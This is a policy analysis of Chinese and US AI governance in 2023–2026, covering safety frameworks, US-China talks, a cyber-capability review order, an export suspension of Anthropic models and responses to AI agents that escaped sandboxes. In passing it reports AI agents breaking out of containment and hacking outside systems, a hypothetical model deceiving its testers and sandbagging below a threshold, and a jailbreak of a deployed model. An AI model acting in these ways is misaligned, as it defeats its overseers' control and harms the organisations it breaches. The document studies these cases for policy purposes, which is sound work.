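Chinese AI companies have binding duties that their American rivals do not, but most of these concern the content that AI services show the public. Chinese officials also write about loss of control, and did so more directly in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, but they do so in diplomatic proposals, accounts of leaders' speeches and technical guidance, none of which legally binds developers.

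### From a diplomatic phrase to a stated principle

China was calling for human control of AI before it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In July 2023, its ambassador to the United Nations asked the Security Council to give priority to safety and human control, according to AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*. That October, China made a broader proposal in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), asking countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". It also asked developers to make AI more predictable and always keep it under human control, and warned against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. The initiative does not explain how people might lose control of AI.

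TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, gave an explanation in September 2024 in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which it wrote to put the Initiative into practice. The framework described a future risk that AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. That is far more specific than the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control". But TC260 put it at the end of a long list of risks that included illegal content, data leaks, cyberattacks and help with weapons. It classed loss of control as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order.

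The second version of TC260's framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025). In a commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, he wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. He groups threats to all three together, whereas British and American officials usually treat social stability separately.

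Older concerns persisted alongside the new principle. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and about people abusing open-source models, as well as the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

### What "controllable" means

Chinese texts often call for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". This phrase sometimes refers to loss of control, but officials also use the same Chinese word for "controllable" to describe chips and software that China can produce without foreign suppliers. The word for "safe" also means "secure". So a phrase such as "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), is weaker evidence of concern about misalignment than a sentence about AI copying itself.

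The most senior text on the subject, the official account of a Politburo study session in April 2025, has the same ambiguity. At these sessions, members of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, hear from an expert and Xi Jinping sets out his views. The April session was the first on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation with commentary. Xi stressed that China needs to achieve superiority in AI, improve its own chips and software, and use AI to speed up science.

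Xi also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he wanted systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. Such systems would be equally useful against a model that escaped its developer, a wave of deepfakes or a failure in a power grid, and Xi did not specify which emergency he had in mind. In another China Daily account, he urged officials to "firmly grasp the initiative" in both AI development and governance, which makes writing rules part of the competition with other countries.

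The two planning texts that followed were no more explicit. The government presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. The Chinese plan includes safety and controllability among its principles. It proposes risk assessments, testing and oversight that varies with risk, and warns against misuse. Much of the rest concerns computing infrastructure, data and help for developing countries.

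The Party's October 2025 proposals for the five-year plan adopted in 2026 call for using AI throughout the economy and for better laws and ethical guidelines. They also name AI, alongside biology, nuclear technology and space, as a field in which China should strengthen its national security capabilities, but neither passage mentions loss of control.

| Text | On control | Main company it keeps | Status |
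|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI always under human control | Development, equal rights, misuse | Diplomatic proposal |
| Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | AI might copy itself and seek power | Content, cyberattack, social order | Technical guidance |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | Self-reliance, chips, applications | Instruction to officials |
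| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Safety and controllability | Infrastructure, access, misuse | Diplomatic proposal |
| Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Prevention of loss of control as a principle | Content, abuse of open-source models | Technical guidance |
| Party proposals for the five-year plan, October 2025 | None in the passages on AI above | Adoption, national security | Basis for state planning |

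### Guidance and binding rules

A standards committee can describe a risk and recommend measures against it, but it cannot fine a company that ignores them. Binding duties and penalties come from the legislature or from a ministry acting under a law. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* lists the first framework as "enacted" and as applying mainly to the private sector, which could be mistaken for a binding rule, but no company has to follow it. The five-year plan has more authority, since ministries and provinces are expected to work towards its goals, but it also places no duties on developers.

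Guidance can still become law in stages. In November 2023 Gao Lin, a CAC official, proposed using the Initiative to guide the development of standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. TC260 then wrote the framework. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the second version as giving detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. TC260 would then have to turn those recommendations into precise standards, and regulators would have to use the standards when deciding whether a service may operate. TC260 has already written technical requirements of this kind for chatbots, with a strong emphasis on banned content.

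China's main binding measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require companies that offer generative AI services to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that threatens state power or national unity. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitor AI risks and supervise safety more closely, but it does not tell developers what to test for.

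If a Chinese company built the model in the test case and wanted to offer it to the public, the model would have to go through the security assessment. The result would depend heavily on the model's answers on politics and very little on its behaviour towards its overseers. The model might fail if it lied to the assessors about something they were checking, but otherwise its deception could easily go unnoticed. If the company used the model only inside its laboratory, the 2023 measures would not apply, because they exempt development that involves no service to the public.

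Even so, Chinese regulators, unlike American ones, can block a chatbot's release. They currently use this power mainly to control content. If they wanted to hold back models that deceive their overseers, they could add a test for deception to the existing procedure, while the United States would first have to create a procedure.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The nearest Chinese equivalent to UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association. It links existing universities and research institutes and represents them abroad, so it is more like a coalition than a state laboratory with its own testing staff. The association circulated documents about its work around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. An anonymous author in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that one of the association's more ambitious aims was to set early-warning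 thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

The Seoul ministers had planned similar thresholds, but later summits dropped the work, so the association could finish what those governments had not. However, the association cannot make companies measure their models against a threshold, and a document circulated at a summit partly serves to promote the organization that wrote it.

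### Sincere concern or diplomatic positioning?

The Initiative's timing supports reading it as diplomatic positioning. Xi announced it in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports to China. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quotes its opposition to "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", a clear complaint about American policy. The letter in the Permanent Representative of China to the United Nations' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) shows that within days China's ambassador sent the text to the UN secretary-general and asked him to circulate it to the General Assembly. Gao Lin also proposed promoting the Initiative "across various platforms and occasions".

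Officials also wrote the frameworks with foreign readers in mind. They published the second version in Chinese and English, and in its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC said it hoped the framework would advance cooperation through multilateral bodies. An expert quoted by China Daily said that China was aligning itself with international norms and offering "a China solution". China also has an obvious reason to favour talks on shared dangers, because it is behind in advanced chips and those dangers are an argument against excluding it.

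Diplomacy alone, however, does not explain Xi's instructions to the Politburo on early warning. The Party published them, but their main audience was the officials who would have to carry them out. The newsletter AI Safety in China read the session as a strong signal that the top leadership was paying more attention to both development and safety. ChinaTalk saw similarities between Xi's language and the association's documents, and concluded that top leaders were listening to safety-minded experts such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Similar wording is only modest evidence of influence, because officials and academics in China often use the same stock phrases.

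Some influential Chinese experts take loss of control seriously but reject the slower pace that American companies have proposed. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, they responded to new essays in which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged more caution. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered above all else, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report by DonanımHaber. But he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, which is close to a definition of misalignment. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan said that AI had already begun to help improve itself.

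China's lack of a binding rule on loss of control is only limited evidence that its stated concern is insincere. Britain has no such rule either, yet its government funds a great deal of research on the subject. Outsiders can read what UK AISI publishes and see its grants, while China's spending on loss of control is much harder to trace. Xi probably both worries about AI escaping control and sees that saying so helps China abroad. Requiring Chinese developers to test for deception would be better evidence of concern than another declaration, because it would impose a burden on Chinese companies.

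### Nuclear weapons and the AI dialogue with Washington

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They were mainly concerned that commanders would hand such a decision to a machine, which is the gradual route to loss of control described in the British discussion paper of 2023. Their agreement was a political statement with no means of checking compliance, and it did not cover how companies train or test models.

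The Chinese and US governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI in general. They discussed them again in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent said the two sides would set up a hotline and try to reach a common understanding of major risks such as out-of-control agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). At the White House a few days later, Xi told President Trump that the two powers had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026).

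The two governments then published nearly identical accounts of their agreement, which are compared in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese State Council said "in" November. The White House also called AI "Super Intelligence", its preferred name, while the State Council used "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Neither account of the dialogue mentioned loss of control, although Bessent and Xi had both just raised it.

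They also left "incident" undefined. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, proposed an agenda that would have addressed this. Under it, the two sides would first decide which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. The answers would determine whether a developer's government had to tell the other about a model that deceived its developer in a laboratory, as in the test case.

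The channel would matter most if one country's AI agent broke into the other's systems without orders. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would help only if the other side believed the explanation, and a state that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent. Technical evidence that the agent acted alone would make the explanation more credible, but it might also reveal how an American or Chinese company builds its models.

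Bessent raised expectations on 10 November by saying the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department placed new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

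Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

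The main reported result was on military AI: Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement because it also covers conventional operations. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese account included Xi's general remark about human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech outlet also asked what human involvement would require, since a commander could approve a whole operation once or confirm each strike.

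Bessent insisted that competition would continue and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The military understanding fits that aim more easily than limits on AI development would, because it imposes no requirements on the companies. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article published by the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

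The dialogue was due to take place on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. If it did, neither government appears to have announced a result, and by early December they had not publicly defined an incident.

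## Cyber misuse and the US executive order of June 2026

The White House's July 2025 Action Plan left the release of AI models to their developers. Less than a year later, the White House asked one developer to hold back a model because it was so good at hacking. In June 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary review for models with that ability. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an export order that led the same developer to take two newer models offline.

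### The request to Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of security flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic at first limited access to roughly 50 organisations, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

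Within weeks the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos further, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials reportedly worried that the model would be misused if it got into the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without reducing the government's own access.

The White House had no specific legal authority for the request, and Anthropic could have refused. But the company was in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply chain risk and so barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic was suing to overturn the label, and a refusal could have made relations worse. Meanwhile, staff at the National Security Agency (NSA) were testing Mythos, and the White House was reportedly working on guidance to let other agencies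 use it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

### The draft that Trump would not sign

Officials had been considering a more formal review since at least the spring. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made it mandatory. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials publicly compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines. By late May, the draft made the review voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

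The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign the draft order, then abruptly cancelled the event. Lennett attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. A review could have delayed releases by Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", referring to people who fear an AI catastrophe. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of the American lead over China, and told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

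He signed a revised order on 2 June. It was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The main change reduced the government's maximum access to a model from 90 days to 30. This won Sacks's support. In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he called the change "a game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases. He added that lawyers had assured him the 30 days were calendar days, not business days. His support for the shorter review suggests that he had objected mainly to the delay, and less to government testing itself.

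### How the review works

The official text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It has four parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.
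2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences first.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release, so the government would normally see the model before anyone else outside the company. Mondaq points out that the order has no criteria for choosing the partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the choice against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department makes his concern plausible.

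Developers can decline to share a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, according to Breaking Defense (2026). They may not learn the result, because the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". The label itself creates no duty under the order, but it could affect how customers and other agencies treat the company.

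Section 3(c) states that nothing in "this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. That rules out using the new review as a licence, but it does not stop an agency from restricting a model under another law. Even without this provision, according to Just Security, the administration would have needed an existing or new statute to create a licensing system lawfully.

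Much of the rest of the order is about defence. The Treasury would lead a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches. Where appropriate, CISA would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models. The attorney general would give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including with AI agents, a provision written on the assumption that a person is behind the agent.

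The order does not mention loss of control, deception or misalignment. It also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, so it covers only part of misuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Wall Street Journal that the "ultimate threat" from AI was that somebody might create something ten times worse than Covid. But he became one of the officials responsible for a benchmark that measures only hacking.

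### The test case under the order

The NSA would not designate the model in the test case, because the model is weak at cyberattack. The order has no threshold for training compute or developer revenue, so neither would affect the decision. The model's deception of its overseers would matter only if it hid an ability to hack.

A model could stay below the threshold by deliberately doing badly on the benchmark, and the model in the test case already deceives its testers. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to minimise this risk. The American order does not, though the NSA's classified procedure may include a check for it. If testers uncovered real hacking skill, the government could get early access to the model because of that skill, not because of the dishonesty.

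| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers in the definition | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Cyberattack |
| Threshold for a general model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, as a provisional rule | Classified score for cyber capability |
| Who sets or applies it | Commerce Department | Director of the NSA |
| Developer's duty | Report training plans, security measures and certain test results | None |
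| Government access to the model | None required | Voluntary, up to 30 days |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Sacks wrote that the review should be even narrower, applying only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to each new version of an existing model. That would spare companies and testers a lot of repetitive work, but small improvements can add up, and a new version may have tendencies the old one lacked.

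### Implementation in private

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to The Next Web, but would not say what it contained. The next day, several large technology companies met in Washington to review what Forlini (2026) describes as the current draft. The White House had no plans to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order does not require publication and explicitly classifies the benchmarking process.

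Some of this secrecy has a purpose, because a published benchmark could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and detailed tests of hacking could help hackers. Neither reason applies to a plain statement of which kinds of danger count. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions that remained open, including which models it covers. He also asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models.

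Outsiders have lost another source of information. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. The centre has a new name built around the term "Super Intelligence". Two former officials said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would politicise its findings, while others thought it could give the centre more influence.

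In early December, as far as anyone without a security clearance could tell, the threshold covered only cyber capability, so the test case would still fall outside it. Companies that signed a separate voluntary accord in September agreed to announce by 31 December a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These are the companies' own controls and do not change which models the NSA designates.

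### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using two models it had launched days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Fable 5 was built on Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, as well as those abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

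The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. The company said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to everyone.

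Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but it conceded that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak and said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The government's case was harder to assess because officials did not publish their evidence. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the warning came from a trusted partner that CNN identified as Amazon. Under Secretary Kessler, who runs the export bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

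Commerce relied on an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. The first applies to exports for military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain what military intelligence use the models had. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

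Neither provision settles whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released". A Fable user gets answers without seeing the model's weights. The export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can extract a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable form as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the government's authority.

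The government eased the restrictions in the last full week of June, allowing a select group of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, after a review, Commerce lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side explained what technical changes, if any, had led to the decision.

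OpenAI was launching GPT-5.6 at about the same time. The company said it was complying with a similar request to release the model first to a small group of trusted partners, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

### A turn towards safety, or control of an asset?

One reason to see the June order as a turn towards safety is that the administration had done little before it. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls the order the administration's first action to directly confront the national security implications of advanced models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a benchmark able to show when a model has become dangerous is a sturdier basis for oversight than Biden's order. That is probably right for hacking, because testing a model directly shows more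 about what it can do than the amount of computing power used to train it. Biden's broader definition did include loss of control, but his order provided no reliable test for that risk.

Hacking tests are also relevant to misalignment. The NSA could use its 30 days of early access to watch what a model does unprompted, and staff might notice deception while looking for software flaws and warn the developer. However, the order does not instruct them to look for deception, and the developer could still release the model.

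OpenAI called the order "an important step forward" but wanted binding rules and mandatory testing by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder adds that such rules would also favour large, well-funded companies. Senator Bernie Sanders said the voluntary order did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

Other critics thought the government had gained too much power. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order a win for the "military-industrial complex". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) found it notable that an intelligence agency makes the final decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. An intelligence agency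 has the expertise to judge hacking tools, but it may also want to use them, so it may have conflicting interests when a model is very good at finding flaws.

The suspension of Fable 5 is stronger evidence that officials wanted to keep a valuable capability from other countries than that they were worried about safety. It restricted access by nationality, though an American criminal could misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign one. But Commerce had no general power to recall a dangerous model, and officials who feared any kind of misuse might have used export law because it was the only tool they had. They may also have expected Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that the government's bad relationship with Anthropic makes it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or trying to hurt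 the company.

The reported worry about computing power, the selection of partners and the early return of Mythos 5 to American companies and agencies suggest that the government wanted to use the most capable models as well as guard against them. Those aims are compatible with protecting the public from hackers, because defenders who get a model first can repair flaws before attackers find them. The government did turn towards security, which included some control of the models as an asset, but the evidence that it also turned towards preventing loss of control over AI is weak.

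Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions that UK AISI discovered four weeks after Commerce cleared the model. Reviewers checking whether users could get round its safeguards would have had little reason to look for such behaviour.

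## Government responses to AI agents that acted without authorization, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident OpenAI called unprecedented. Until then, governments had discussed loss of control mostly as a future danger. The White House responded with a voluntary accord and a new task force. Members of Congress proposed bills that would let officials stop a model, but none had become law by early December.

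### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with safeguards intentionally left off. The agents escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and entered several outside systems, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and they reached test solutions stored in Hugging Face's database, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

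On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error gave the model internet access.

The OpenAI case is the best evidence of misalignment among these cases, because its agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. At Anthropic and Meta, people had accidentally left a connection open, and the models may have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. Better network settings might have prevented those two cases without any change to the models.

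### Investigations and the Security Council

The European Commission could question the companies under the AI Act, but American officials had no federal law on frontier models to enforce, so they relied on general powers. By late October, federal regulators, state attorneys general and congressional committees were investigating AI companies more aggressively, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley had opened a probe of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach.

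On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the probe had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it was not a response to that disclosure. The FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers, even where no law sets a safety standard. It could therefore act against the developer in the test case if the developer had advertised its model as honest, but not simply because the model deceives its overseers.

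The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September and urged the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The briefing created no duties for states or companies. A day earlier, the president of the United States, where both companies are based, had told the UN General Assembly that he would not slow AI down.

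### From "hoax" to accord

The Trump administration had begun work on AI security before OpenAI's disclosure. On 14 July it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI discovers. Three days later Bloomberg reported that officials were considering a watchdog for frontier models, modeled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. After the disclosure, Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to a Reuters report cited by Nairametrics.

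On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower progress in AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also said, in remarks reported by Axios, that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

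His question could be a reason to take the executives seriously, since people rarely ask for rules that would ruin them unless they are worried. The executives might also expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more, as Vance had suggested in Paris. Trump pursued neither possibility. Speaking of superintelligence, he told the General Assembly on 22 September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

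A week later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business. The text is one page long, and Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing". The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.
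2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The first layer covers misuse and part of loss of control, because an agent that leaves its sandbox gains unintended access to a technical system whether or not a person directed it to. The accord is broader than Trump's June order, which covered only models' hacking abilities. The summer's incidents are the most likely reason for the broader scope.

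The White House made the accord more specific on 3 December. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors could start work a month before the standards they are supposed to audit are in place. The accord's stated purpose for monitoring alignment is to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Unlike the 2025 Action Plan, the accord uses "alignment" in a recognisable sense, though a narrow one.

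If the developer in the test case had signed, it would have to set up all four layers. Its model deceives people but has not entered any system without permission, so the first layer might not cover the deception. A good auditor might still object that a company cannot rely on monitoring when the model deceives its monitors. The auditor would report this objection to the board committee, but the company could release the model anyway.

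The accord says only that making these commitments law may make sense "over time". Crowell & Moring also sees an antitrust risk in the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. This risk gives the companies themselves a reason to want legislation, since a statute could require all of them to slow down in the same circumstances, whereas a private agreement to do so might be illegal.

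### A new name and a task force

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law permits. Trump had said at the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The order does not affect statutes or older documents, but it gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition that Congress could adopt.

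The new name is weak evidence of how Trump ranks the dangers, but it makes the debate harder to follow because researchers already used "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. A bill to ban superintelligence and an official policy of promoting Super Intelligence can now be about quite different systems. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 9 percent of respondents preferred the new name, while 53 percent preferred "artificial intelligence".

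On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its stated purpose, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", is explicitly competitive. It must also report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, after consulting consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators, AI companies and others. The report is due at the beginning of February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement.

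Four officials lead the Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The FTC is investigating some of the companies whose cooperation the Force needs.

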